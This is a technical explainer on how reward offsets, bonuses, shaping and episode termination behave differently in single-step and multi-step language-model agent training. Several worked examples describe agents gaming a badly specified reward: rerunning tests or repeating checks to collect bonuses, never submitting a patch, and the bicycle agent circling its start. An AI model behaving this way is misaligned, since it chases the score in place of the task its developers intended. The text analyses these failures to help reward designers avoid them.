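# Reward formulations that agree in single-step training but diverge in multi-step agents

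## What single-step and multi-step training are

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its behaviour a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It can make a model's answers more helpful and its mathematics more often correct, and prepare it for tasks that take many actions, such as repairing software or searching the web.

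A developer defining a reward can add a fixed bonus to every score, give later rewards less weight, or split one score among the parts of an attempt. In some kinds of training these choices make no difference to what the model learns, but in others they can change which behaviour scores best.

Single-step and multi-step training differ in whether an action affects what the model faces later. In the single-step setting, called a contextual bandit, the model sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward, and the action does not affect the next situation. In the multi-step setting, called a Markov decision process (MDP), each action yields a reward and also influences the next situation, or state, in which the model acts again.

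*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares single-step and multi-step training. When developers train a model on human preferences, each episode is a single step that starts with a prompt and ends after one response. Training maximises the expected score of that response and needs no discount factor. An agent's training has multiple steps. Tool results and user messages change the state between actions, and training maximises a sum of rewards over time. *RAGEN* (2025) makes the same distinction. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) classed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a contextual bandit because the model takes no further action on a prompt after answering it.

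### The basic quantities

Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report. It can write a patch immediately, which works with probability 0.6. Or it can run the program's tests first, which earns no reward, and write the patch after seeing the output, which raises the probability to 0.8. A working patch earns a reward of 1 and a broken one earns 0.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) give the standard definitions, in slightly different notation. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up rewards. The last column of the table applies each definition to an agent that tests first in half its attempts, with a discount factor of 1.

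| Term | Formula | Plain reading | In the bug example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | s | The situation in which the agent acts | The bug report; after testing, the report plus the test output |
| Action | a | One choice | "Patch" or "run the tests" |
| Policy | π(a∣s) | The probability of taking action a in state s | 0.5 for each action at the start |
| Discount factor | γ, between 0 and 1 | The weight that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay | 1 |
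| Return | G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | The sum of rewards over the episode, later ones weighted by γ | 1 if the patch works, 0 if not |
| Expected return | J(π) = E[G] | The average return of an agent that follows π | 0.7 |
| Value | V(s) = E[G∣s] | The expected return from state s onward | 0.7 at the start, 0.8 after testing |
| Action value | Q(s, a) = E[G∣s, a] | The expected return after taking a in s | 0.6 for patching, 0.8 for testing |
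| Advantage | A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) | How much better a is than the expectation in s | −0.1 for patching, +0.1 for testing |

Running the tests earns a reward of 0 but has a positive advantage. Its value comes entirely from the state it leads to, so that value appears only in quantities that include later rewards. In the single-step setting, the return is a single reward, the action value is the action's expected reward, and the discount factor has no effect because the only reward has weight γ⁰ = 1.

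### When two reward definitions are equivalent

People may call two reward definitions equivalent in several senses. The weakest is that both have the same best policy. Suppose the bug example also includes the option of giving up, which never works, and each option is a single action. One scoring rule gives an expected reward of 0.8 for testing first, 0.6 for patching at once and 0 for giving up. Another gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0, so testing first is the best policy under both.

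A stricter requirement is that both rules rank all policies alike, including policies that mix actions at random. The two rules here do not meet it. An agent that flips a coin between testing first and giving up can expect 0.4, which is worse than always patching at once under the rule that scores patching at 0.6, but better under the rule that scores it at 0.1. For single choices, it is well known that two scoring rules rank every mixture of options identically if and only if one rule is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

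Skalse and Abate also prove the multi-step counterpart. In a fixed environment with a fixed discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by some combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping (adding a term built from a function of the state, covered in the next section), and shifting reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing its average reward. Shaping depends on the discount factor, and shifting reward among outcomes depends on the transition probabilities. Two reward functions can therefore rank policies the same way in one environment and differently in another, which does not happen when a reward attaches directly to a single action. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) requires two rewards to share their best policies whatever the transition probabilities are, a stricter standard that only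 positive scaling and shaping meet.

Skalse and colleagues point out that practical algorithms often have no guarantee of finding the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, including inferior ones. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that if an added reward term preserves the best policies for every original reward, it also preserves the entire ranking. Preserving the best policies and preserving the ranking differ only when the term is checked against one particular reward, as in the example with 0.6 and 0.1.

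The last sense concerns the training procedure: two definitions are equivalent if they produce the same update to the model. Most methods for language models follow the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change of the model raises the expected return fastest. With a discount factor of 1 it is

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ∣sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Training raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of actions with negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it doubles every advantage and therefore the length of a plain gradient step. Adding a constant to a single-step reward raises Q and V by the same amount, so the advantage doesn't change.

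This gives two labels for the effects in the later sections. An objective difference changes which policy is best. An update difference changes how training updates the policy but leaves the best policy the same, and it includes cases where only the ranking of the inferior policies changes. A training procedure that always found the best policy would eliminate update differences but not objective differences. Real training falls well short of that, so an update difference can affect the resulting model just as much as an objective difference.

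### Tokens, turns and trajectories

It is not obvious what counts as one action for a language model. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A turn is one complete response, followed by a reply from a user or a tool. A trajectory is the whole sequence of turns in one attempt at a task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training divides credit among actions, adds the segment, which is longer than a token but shorter than a turn.

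The three units differ greatly in scale. According to Zhang, a single answer to a school-level maths problem takes about 500 tokens, and one to a hard competition problem can take more than 30,000. Agent trajectories run from ten to over a hundred turns. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt.

For agents, the turn is often the natural unit because the environment responds only to complete turns. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an action is a whole sequence of tokens, such as a typed command that the environment executes only when it is complete. The training code places the turn's reward on the last token.

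### Why a single answer counts as one step

Even a single answer can be treated as a multi-step episode, with one step per token. In the usual formulation, as Yang and colleagues describe it, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token appended. The reward is typically 0 until the end, when the finished answer receives its score, and the discount factor is commonly 1.

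The steps collapse into one. Write x for the prompt and y for the answer, with tokens y₁ to yₙ. Appending a token is deterministic, and nothing from outside intervenes between one token and the next. The probability of the whole answer is therefore the product of the token probabilities:

π(y∣x) = π(y₁∣x) · π(y₂∣x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ∣x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Since the only reward comes at the end, the return is simply the score R(x, y) of the finished answer. The expected return for the prompt is

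J = Σ π(y∣x) · R(x, y), summed over all possible answers y

which is the single-step objective with the whole answer as the action. The gradient agrees too. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so raising the probability of an answer in proportion to its score is the same operation as raising the probability of each of its tokens in proportion to that score.

This argument depends mainly on deterministic appending. If a developer also scored intermediate tokens, the sum of those scores would still be a function of the finished answer, so the objective would keep its single-step form. A discount factor below 1 would multiply the final score by γⁿ⁻¹, favouring short correct answers over long ones, but each answer would still get one score.

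The reduction settles the objective and leaves open how to divide the credit. A method that could estimate which tokens led to a correct answer might learn faster than one that treats them all alike, even though both aim at the same best policy. The two most common algorithms differ on this point. GRPO, group relative policy optimization, samples several attempts at the same task and gives attempt i the advantage

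Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the attempt receives this number. If three of four attempts succeed, with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each token of a successful attempt receives about +0.58 and each token of the failed one about −1.73. Adding 3 to all four rewards, or multiplying them by 10, does not change these advantages. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually trains a second network, the critic, to estimate values, and scores individual actions against those estimates. It also limits how far the policy can move in one update.

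Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, object to calling this kind of training multi-step. They single out two assumptions: the state is only the tokens so far, and training spreads the final reward evenly over those tokens. Under these assumptions, they argue, the prompt is the context of a bandit problem, the complete answer is the one choice, and writing tokens is just how the model assembles it. They also argue that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards reduces to a form of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model writes answers, a checker sorts them, and training makes correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely.

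To test this, Samineni and colleagues trained several small and mid-sized open models both ways. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-8B scored 92.1% with GRPO, 91.8% with PPO and 91.5% with filtered fine-tuning. Results were less uniform on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, where the smallest Qwen model scored about 38% with either GRPO or filtered fine-tuning, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 71.4% with GRPO and 65.9% with filtered fine-tuning.

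The bandit part of the critique follows from the algebra above and seems right. The equivalence with supervised fine-tuning is looser, because the derivation drops GRPO's penalty for drifting away from the starting model and assumes that the limits on update size never take effect. GRPO also weights right and wrong answers according to how often the model succeeds, whereas the filtered version weights them equally. A gap of five and a half points on Countdown suggests that these details can matter. On the same task, PPO's critic brought no visible gain, even though it can score individual tokens. All of these experiments used problems that a model solves in one answer, so they provide no evidence about agents.

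### What a reply from outside changes

Put a user or a tool between two responses and the argument fails. Write hₜ for the history before turn t, aₜ for the model's response and oₜ for the reply. The probability of a trajectory is now a product over turns of

π(aₜ∣hₜ) · P(oₜ∣hₜ, aₜ)

and the second factor belongs to the environment. The model cannot compose the trajectory as one long answer, because part of the text comes from elsewhere and the best next response depends on it. An agent that wrote "run the tests" and then wrote the patch without waiting for the output would gain nothing from testing.

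The reply matters because it carries information that the model's own output did not contain. It does not have to be random. *A Practitioner's Guide* assumes a deterministic environment. In one of its examples, a text game, the agent types "go south" and reads that it is standing in front of a garden. The same command from the same place would always produce the same reply, but the agent did not know about the garden before it moved.

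In *Agent-R1* (2025), a training framework that treats each turn as a step, the software can append the environment's feedback, summarise it or reorganise it before the model acts again, so the next state isn't always the old text with something appended. *SAPO* (2026) describes a format in which each response contains a passage of reasoning and a command, but only the command reaches the environment. Tokens in the reasoning can therefore change the world outside the conversation only through the command that follows them.

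Single-step and multi-step training also differ in where the training situations come from. In single-step training, the prompts come from a fixed dataset, so the model's behavior doesn't affect which ones it sees. In multi-step training, the agent's policy partly determines which states it encounters. A model that has learned to test first will spend much more of its training reading test output, and will have more chances to get better at it. A small change in the reward can therefore alter the later training data as well as the score of the action it applies to.

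Agents also often see only part of the state. For example, an earlier command may have altered a file that never appears in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues stress that the same text can correspond to different underlying states, so they use a partially observable MDP. The derivations in later sections use an ordinary MDP and treat the agent's full history of observations and actions as the state.

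### The bug example in both settings

Suppose the coding agent only chooses a plan, either "patch at once" or "test first", and a script carries it out and returns one score. This is a single-step problem with two actions, whose rewards are 0.6 and 0.8. Adding a constant c changes the rewards to 0.6 + c and 0.8 + c, which leaves their order the same. A discount factor has no effect because the single reward has weight γ⁰ = 1. If a developer instead treated the score as arriving one step later, both rewards would be multiplied by the same γ. Testing first therefore has the higher return under any added constant and any positive discount factor.

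In multi-step training, the agent acts one step at a time. Patching at once is a one-step episode, and testing first is a two-step episode. With a discount factor of 1 and nothing added to the reward, the expected returns are still 0.6 for patching at once and 0.8 for testing first, so testing first still wins. But any per-step bonus, penalty or discount in the reward definition now affects the two plans unequally. The later sections change one choice in the definition at a time and check whether testing first still wins.

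## Adding to or transforming the reward

In single-step training, a bonus f(s) that depends on the situation but not on the action leaves the best action unchanged, as a constant does, because every action in that situation gains the same amount. Applying an increasing function to the expected reward also leaves the best action unchanged. For example, if expected rewards are positive, the action with the highest one also has the highest square.

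Neither result carries over to several steps.

### Bonuses that depend on the state

In the multi-step bug example, an agent that patches at once never receives test output. Suppose the developer adds a bonus f to the reward for acting in the state where the tests have run. The expected return is still 0.6 for patching at once but becomes 0.8 + f for testing first, so patching at once is better when f is below −0.2. A developer might add such a penalty for ordinary reasons, for example to reduce computing costs by discouraging long contexts. Because test output is long, subtracting 0.3 whenever the model works from a long context makes patching without tests the best policy.

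The penalty still doesn't change how actions rank within the state where it applies. If the agent has read the test output and can choose between two patches, both lose 0.3 and the better patch stays better. But the penalty distorts the choice one step earlier, because it lowers the value of the "tests run" state and so the action value of running the tests. In single-step training, no action leads to a later state, so the penalty has no earlier choice to distort.

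A positive bonus can be as harmful if the agent can stay in the state. Suppose f = 0.05 and the limit is ten turns. An agent that runs the tests, reruns them eight times and patches on the last turn collects the bonus nine times. Its expected return is 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25, compared with 0.85 for patching on the second turn.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small version of the classic bicycle example. A bicycle must move right along a row of positions to a goal worth 100, and each move costs 1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move to the right. Each move right then earns 2 and each move left still costs 1, so riding back and forth forever earns 1 per round trip and eventually more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 on a more complicated bicycle task. They rewarded driving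 towards the goal but did not punish driving away from it, and the agent drove in circles around its starting point.

### Order-preserving transformations

Suppose one path earns 3 and then 3, while another earns 5 and then 0. The first path is better, with a total of 6 against 5. If the developer squares each reward, the totals become 9 + 9 = 18 and 25 + 0 = 25, so the second path now has the higher total. If each path were a single action with a reward of 6 or 5, squaring would give 36 and 25 and keep the order. The order changes over multiple steps because the sum of the squares is not the square of the sum. Squaring favours returns concentrated in one step, while a square root favours returns spread over many steps.

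Even in one step, the guarantee applies only to expected rewards. If one action always gives a reward of 3 and another gives 5 or 0 with equal probability, the expected rewards are 3 and 2.5, but the expected squared rewards are 9 and 12.5. Transforming noisy rewards before averaging them can therefore change the best action, for the same reason that transforming the rewards in a sequence before adding them can.

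This problem mostly doesn't arise when the reward is always 0 or 1. An increasing function that maps 0 to 0 can only change the 1 to another positive number, which is the same as multiplying every reward by that number. Squaring therefore doesn't change the winner in the bug example. A function that maps 0 to some other value is riskier because it also adds a constant to every unrewarded step, and longer episodes accumulate more of it.

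Skalse and colleagues show that this matters when a developer infers a reward from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. In some environments, error-free comparisons determine the reward only up to an increasing transformation that preserves zero. Such a transformation can change which policy is best, so two rewards can agree on every comparison and still favour different policies when outcomes depend on chance. Noisy comparisons can be more informative. If people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, the developer can use their error rate to infer how large the gap is as well as which option is better.

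### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a bonus that remains neutral over several steps. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves. Over an episode of N steps, the added rewards come to

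[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)]

Every potential between the first and the last state appears twice, with the same weight and opposite signs. The sum telescopes, and the shaped return G′ is

G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has potential 0, this is G − Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

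In the bug example, suppose γ = 1 and the potential is 0.5 for the bug report, 0.9 for the "tests run" state and 0 at the end.

| Plan | Expected task reward | Shaping at step 1 | Shaping at step 2 | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch at once | 0.6 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | none | 0.1 |
| Test first | 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | 0.3 |

Testing first still yields 0.2 more reward, and would with any other potentials for the first two states. The 0.3 penalty for a long context was in effect half of a shaping term, because it subtracted reward when the agent left the "tests run" state but added none when the agent entered it. Adding 0.3 for running the tests would restore the original gap. Shaping also fixes the bicycle example. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, each move left subtracts an extra 3, and a round trip loses 2 in total, as it did before the designer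 changed the reward.

The same result holds for action values. With a final potential of 0, shaping changes Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s) for every policy. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, as Klassen notes. The two shifts cancel in the advantage, Q − V. A policy-gradient method with exact advantages would therefore make the same update with or without shaping, so any benefit must come from the use of estimates in real training.

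The potential can make those estimates much easier. Suppose Φ(s) equals V*(s), the value of the state under the best policy. The expected shaped reward for one action is then

E[r + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

which is the action's advantage under the best policy. In the bug example V* is 0.8 both before and after testing. Running the tests earns a shaped reward of 0 and patching at once earns −0.2 on average, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would choose correctly. An ideal potential thus turns a multi-step problem into a series of single-step ones.

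A designer who knew V* would not need to train, but a rough estimate of it may be good enough for shaping. In a grid world from the 1999 paper, each step gives a reward of −1 and moves go in the intended direction about 80% of the time. One of the potentials used there estimates the remaining reward as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with a table of action values makes the same updates whether it receives shaping rewards from a fixed potential or starts with its table set to that potential, so shaping can be seen as a first guess that experience then corrects.

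### Other changes that preserve the best policy

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that only positive scaling and shaping preserve the best policies in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* shows that shaping terms remain the only additions guaranteed to preserve the best policies even when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, as long as the agent might be able to choose between the possible next states through its actions.

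A designer who knows the environment completely has more options. Skalse and colleagues identify exactly which reward changes preserve the set of best policies when the transition probabilities and the discount factor are fixed. The previous section described one such change, which moves reward among an action's outcomes without changing the average. They call it S′-redistribution. Suppose the developer gives a reward of 2 for a working patch and −1.5 for a broken one when the agent patches immediately. With a success probability of 0.6, the expected reward is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, as before.

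That equality depends on the 0.6. If the agent later meets easier bugs, and patching at once works with probability 0.75, patching at once earns an average of 1.125 under the redistributed reward. That is more than the 0.8 for testing first, even though testing first still repairs more bugs. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any choice of expected rewards, some redistribution leaves expected rewards unchanged in the original environment but yields exactly the chosen ones in a new environment, wherever the transition probabilities differ.

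The full class is wider still. A new reward R₂ has the same best policies as the old one if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state and action

with equality exactly for the actions that were best under the old reward. Ψ acts as the new value function. The best actions must achieve it, and the others may fall short by any amount. The earlier change of the reward for patching at once from 0.6 to 0.1 meets the condition with Ψ = 0.8 in both states. To apply the condition deliberately, however, a designer must already know which actions are best, so it is more useful for checking a reward than for designing one.

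| Change to the reward | Best action in one step | Best policy over several steps | Advantages over several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Same | Same in any environment | Scale by the same factor |
| Bonus f(s) for acting in a state | Same | Can change | Can change for actions that affect which states follow |
| Increasing function of the reward | Same if it acts on expected rewards | Can change | Can change |
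| Potential-based shaping | Same; the term reduces to −Φ(s) | Same in any environment if the final potential is 0 | Same |
| S′-redistribution | Same for fixed outcome probabilities | Same for fixed transition probabilities | Same |
| General optimality-preserving change | Same; the top actions stay on top | Same in the environment that defines it | Can change |

Some training objectives also reward randomness in the policy, to keep the agent exploring. Skalse and colleagues show that potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution don't change the best policy under such an objective, but positive scaling can, because doubling the task reward halves the relative weight of randomness.

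### When the potentials do not cancel

The telescoping sum leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on the agent's actions because they influence where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two endings. One action leads to an ending with reward 0 and potential 1000, and the other to an ending with reward 100 and potential 10. The starting state has potential 0. The shaped returns are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the ending with reward 0 has the higher shaped return whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

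An earlier remedy was to give no shaping reward on the last transition. Grześ points out that this only moves the problem back a step, because the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the sum. Setting the potential to zero in the state where an episode stops, including at a step limit, solves the problem because the last transition then subtracts whatever potential the agent has accumulated. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

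In the bug example, an agent could run the tests and then rerun them until it hits the turn limit. If the training code misses this cut-off and leaves the last state's potential at its table value of 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Testing and then patching earns only 0.3, so the best policy is never to patch. If the code sets the final potential to zero, rerunning the tests until the limit earns −0.5. Discounting shrinks the leftover potential in long episodes, but with a discount factor of 1, the common choice for language models, it keeps its full size.

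When only reaching a goal earns a reward, a final potential of zero gives the same shaped return to all episodes from the same start that miss the goal, however close they came. Returns then give the agent no lasting reason to explore near the goal. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) therefore keep non-zero final potentials and accept that the shaped task may have a different best policy. One learner trains on the shaped reward and gathers experience, while another learns from that experience using the original reward. They prove that the second learner still converges to the original best policy, provided the algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose.

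The discount factor in the shaping term must also match the one in training. Suppose training uses γ = 0.9 but the developer adds the undiscounted difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Testing first returns 0.72 + 0.1Φ(tests run) − Φ(bug report), and patching at once returns 0.6 − Φ(bug report). The better choice switches from testing first to patching at once if Φ(tests run) is below −1.2.

Potentials that depend on the agent's action can change which policy is best. A developer might want to give advice about actions, with a potential Φ(s, a) that is high for recommended ones. The shaping terms then sum to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. If the potential is 0.3 for running the tests and 0 for patching at once, the return for testing first falls by 0.3 to 0.5, below the 0.6 for patching at once, so the shaped reward favors the action the developer advised against. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues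 (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, review the known correction, which is to add the potential back to the action value when choosing an action. They also report that a later attempt to combine action-dependent and time-dependent potentials does not preserve the best policy in general.

For a language model, a potential may depend on text the model has already written, because that text is part of the history and therefore of the state. This problem arises if the term that the code subtracts at step t already depends on the response at step t, for example because a judge model rated the agent's new plan before the subtraction. Under a general test from Forbes and colleagues, shaping is safe if, at every step t, the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ does not depend on the action at step t. They needed this broader condition for curiosity bonuses, which can depend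 on everything the agent has done. In two small grid worlds, converting such bonuses to potential form prevented the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy.

A potential may change during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that the best policy stays the same if the code uses each state's potential as it stood when the agent arrived there. The code then subtracts on exit the same value it added on entry, so the sum telescopes as before. If the "tests run" potential were 0.9 on arrival and the code recomputed it as 0.4 before departure, the agent would keep 0.5 for passing through. Devlin and Kudenko also show that a changing potential, unlike a fixed one, is not equivalent to a different starting table of action values, because that table is set before the later changes are known. The agent can converge even if the potential does not.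 The proof covers infinite sequences of steps. Finite episodes still need a potential of zero at the end, a condition that Grześ extends to changing potentials.

### Shaping a search agent

Xie, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, apply shaping to language models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In each turn the model reasons, sends a query and receives passages. At the end it earns a reward if its answer is correct. The potential of a context S is

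Φ(S) = log of the teacher's total probability of writing one of the accepted answers after S

The teacher is a frozen copy of the model in training, which the code replaces with a newer copy from time to time. The reward for turn k is α[Φ(Sₖ) − Φ(Sₖ₋₁)], where α sets the scale. A search gets a positive reward if it makes the correct answer more likely under the teacher, and a negative one if it is distracting.

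Suppose α is 0.1 and the teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 0.05 before a search and 0.4 after it. The search turn receives a shaping reward of 0.1 × log(0.4/0.05), or about 0.21. Xie and colleagues set the potential to zero at the end, so the answering turn receives −0.1 × log 0.4, or about 0.09, whatever the answer. The total is 0.30. If the search were useless and left the probability at 0.05, the search turn would receive 0 and the answering turn 0.30, so shaping adds the same total either way, as the theorem requires. Without the final zero, the total would depend on the last context, and the agent could get more reward by finishing where the teacher gave the correct answer a high probability, even if the agent's own answer was wrong.

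Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, allowing up to four searches per question, and tested them on seven question sets. The table gives exact-match scores, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer.

| Method | 7B, average | 7B, HotpotQA | 7B, MuSiQue | 3B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, final reward only | 37.28 | 34.46 | 8.94 | 30.15 |
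| GRPO, final reward only | 28.54 | 26.54 | 7.20 | 30.86 |
| TIPS (PPO with shaping) | 41.71 | 42.95 | 17.05 | 33.60 |

On the 7B model, TIPS raised the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, from PPO's 45.07 to 51.24. The largest gains came on questions that require combining several facts, such as those in HotpotQA and MuSiQue. On Natural Questions, where most questions are simpler, the gain was about 1.4 points. GRPO's accuracy collapsed after about 320 training steps and PPO's stalled after about 400, while TIPS levelled off at a higher score. Across five models, TIPS improved on PPO by 7% to 34% in relative terms and used about 12% more computation per step.

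PPO and TIPS have the same best policy by design, so these gains come from a difference in their updates. Xie and colleagues set PPO to score each token by the total reward from that point on, minus the critic's estimate. In the example above, that total includes 0.30 from shaping whether the search was useful or useless, because the later turn's shaping reward cancels whatever the search turn gained. In general, every token in a turn receives an offset that depends only on the context before the turn, and an accurate critic would learn the offset and subtract it. If the code follows the published formula, the improvement must come from the critic's errors during training. For instance, shaped returns may be easier to predict. Xie and colleagues compare the shaping term to a change of baseline.

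Their ablations show how much a difference in updates can matter. When they replaced the lagged copy with a different teacher, either Llama3.1-8B or a Qwen3-4B model already trained with TIPS, the 7B model's average fell to 29.0 or 30.0, well below plain PPO. The theorem holds for any fixed teacher, so neither choice changed the best policy. With a large shaping reward, averaging between 0.3 and 1.0 per turn, Qwen3-4B did 3.4% worse than PPO, although it gained 7.3% with a medium scale. Xie and colleagues suggest that large shaping rewards compete with the final reward and make the gradient noisier. But because the shaping terms cancel, shaping of any size leaves the objective unchanged, so only the noise can explain the drop.

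Replacing the teacher every 200 steps worked best, but keeping one teacher for the whole run still beat plain PPO. Even when the teacher is replaced during training, each attempt uses a single teacher throughout, so its potentials still cancel, in line with Devlin and Kudenko's condition. TIPS has so far been used only with PPO. GRPO has no critic to absorb an offset and rescales rewards within each group, so these results don't show how shaping would behave with GRPO. One variant of TIPS withheld the negative turn rewards and scored 35.20, below plain PPO. Removing those rewards breaks the usual cancellation, so the lower score could reflect a changed objective as well as a worse update.

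### Bonuses for good habits

Designers can also reward an agent directly for behaviour that usually helps, such as checking its work. Yi and Song (2026) examine this option in *HARNESSMDP* for an agent's harness, the program around a language model that decides what the model does next. Their controller chooses among seven operations, including retrieving information, drafting, checking, revising and submitting, while the language model stays fixed. They prove that potential-based shaping preserves the controller's best policy over a finite number of steps, even if the potential varies by step, provided the potential is zero at the last step.

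They also give a counterexample for action bonuses. Submitting leads to a good result worth 1, and checking leads to a bad result worth 0, so a bonus above 1 for checking makes checking the best policy. This example has only one step, so it shows that an action bonus, unlike the state bonus in the bug example, can change the best policy in single-step training too. With more steps, a smaller bonus is enough. If checking is harmless and the agent has 20 turns, any positive bonus makes 19 checks followed by a submission better than submitting at once.

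In their experiments, Yi and Song trained the controller on recorded attempts, giving more weight to those that scored above the average for the same task, and used neither shaping nor action bonuses. Accuracy rose from 0.337 to 0.519 on an adapted set of retail customer-service tasks, from 0.415 to 0.547 on database tasks and from 0.712 to 0.812 on coding. These gains came from learning on the final score alone, so they are not evidence for shaping. Across six of the eight task settings, the share of attempts with a check before submission rose from 1 in 1,080 to 113 in 1,080, though the controller got no reward for checking itself. Forcing a check before every submission changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.3 percentage points across all eight settings. Each setting had only 20 test tasks, so small differences mean little, but the pattern suggests that checking helped in some situations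 and was wasted in others, where a fixed bonus would still reward it.

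## Where an episode ends

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in single-step training, but in multi-step training the agent receives the constant once per step. With a discount factor of 1, adding c to the reward for every step changes the return of an N-step episode from G to

G + cN

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds cN to the total reward of an N-step episode. If every episode has the same length, cN is the same for all policies and their ranking does not change. If the agent's actions influence N, a positive c rewards longer episodes and a negative c penalizes them, which can change which policy is best.

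In the bug example, patching at once takes one step and testing first takes two.

| c | Patch at once: 0.6 + c | Test first: 0.8 + 2c | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Patch at once |
| −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Equal |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Test first |
| +0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Test first |

A developer who sets a penalty of 0.3 per turn therefore gets an agent that never tests. That is the right outcome if an extra turn really offsets 30% of the value of a working patch, but a mistake if the developer chose the number only to encourage the agent to work quickly.

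A positive c keeps the return from testing first higher than the return from patching immediately, but it also rewards the agent for rerunning the tests, as the state bonus in the previous section does. With k extra runs before the patch, the return is 0.8 + (2 + k)c, so without a turn limit the agent does best by never patching. Discounting, covered in the next section, weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. With γ = 0.99, collecting c forever is worth 100c, which exceeds the 0.8 + c from patching now whenever c is above about 0.008.

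### Absorbing states

An absorbing state is an imagined state that the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The agent receives a fixed reward at every later step, by convention 0. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that many algorithms implicitly set this reward to 0 by stopping the sum of rewards at the last real step.

Zero is a choice like any other. Suppose the bug example has a limit of ten turns and each unused turn pays e. Patching at once then returns 0.6 + c + 9e and testing first returns 0.8 + 2c + 8e. The gap between them is

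0.2 + c − e

Only the difference between c and e matters. Subtracting 0.3 per turn and adding nothing afterwards creates the same gap as subtracting nothing and adding 0.3 for every turn after the end. If the developer adds the same constant before and after the end, it cancels, because every episode then has ten turns. With discounting, a constant c is also the shaping term of a uniform potential −c/(1 − γ), so setting the final potential to zero, as in the previous section, is equivalent to adding c on every turn forever after the end.

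### Survival and termination bias

Early evidence that where an episode ends matters in practice came from imitation learning. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from an expert rather than from the agent. Two formulas for the agent's reward were common, −log(1 − D) and log D. Both increase with D, so they favour the same action in a single step. Over several steps, −log(1 − D) gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode because it is never negative (survival bias), while log D gives it an incentive to stop early because it is never positive (termination bias).

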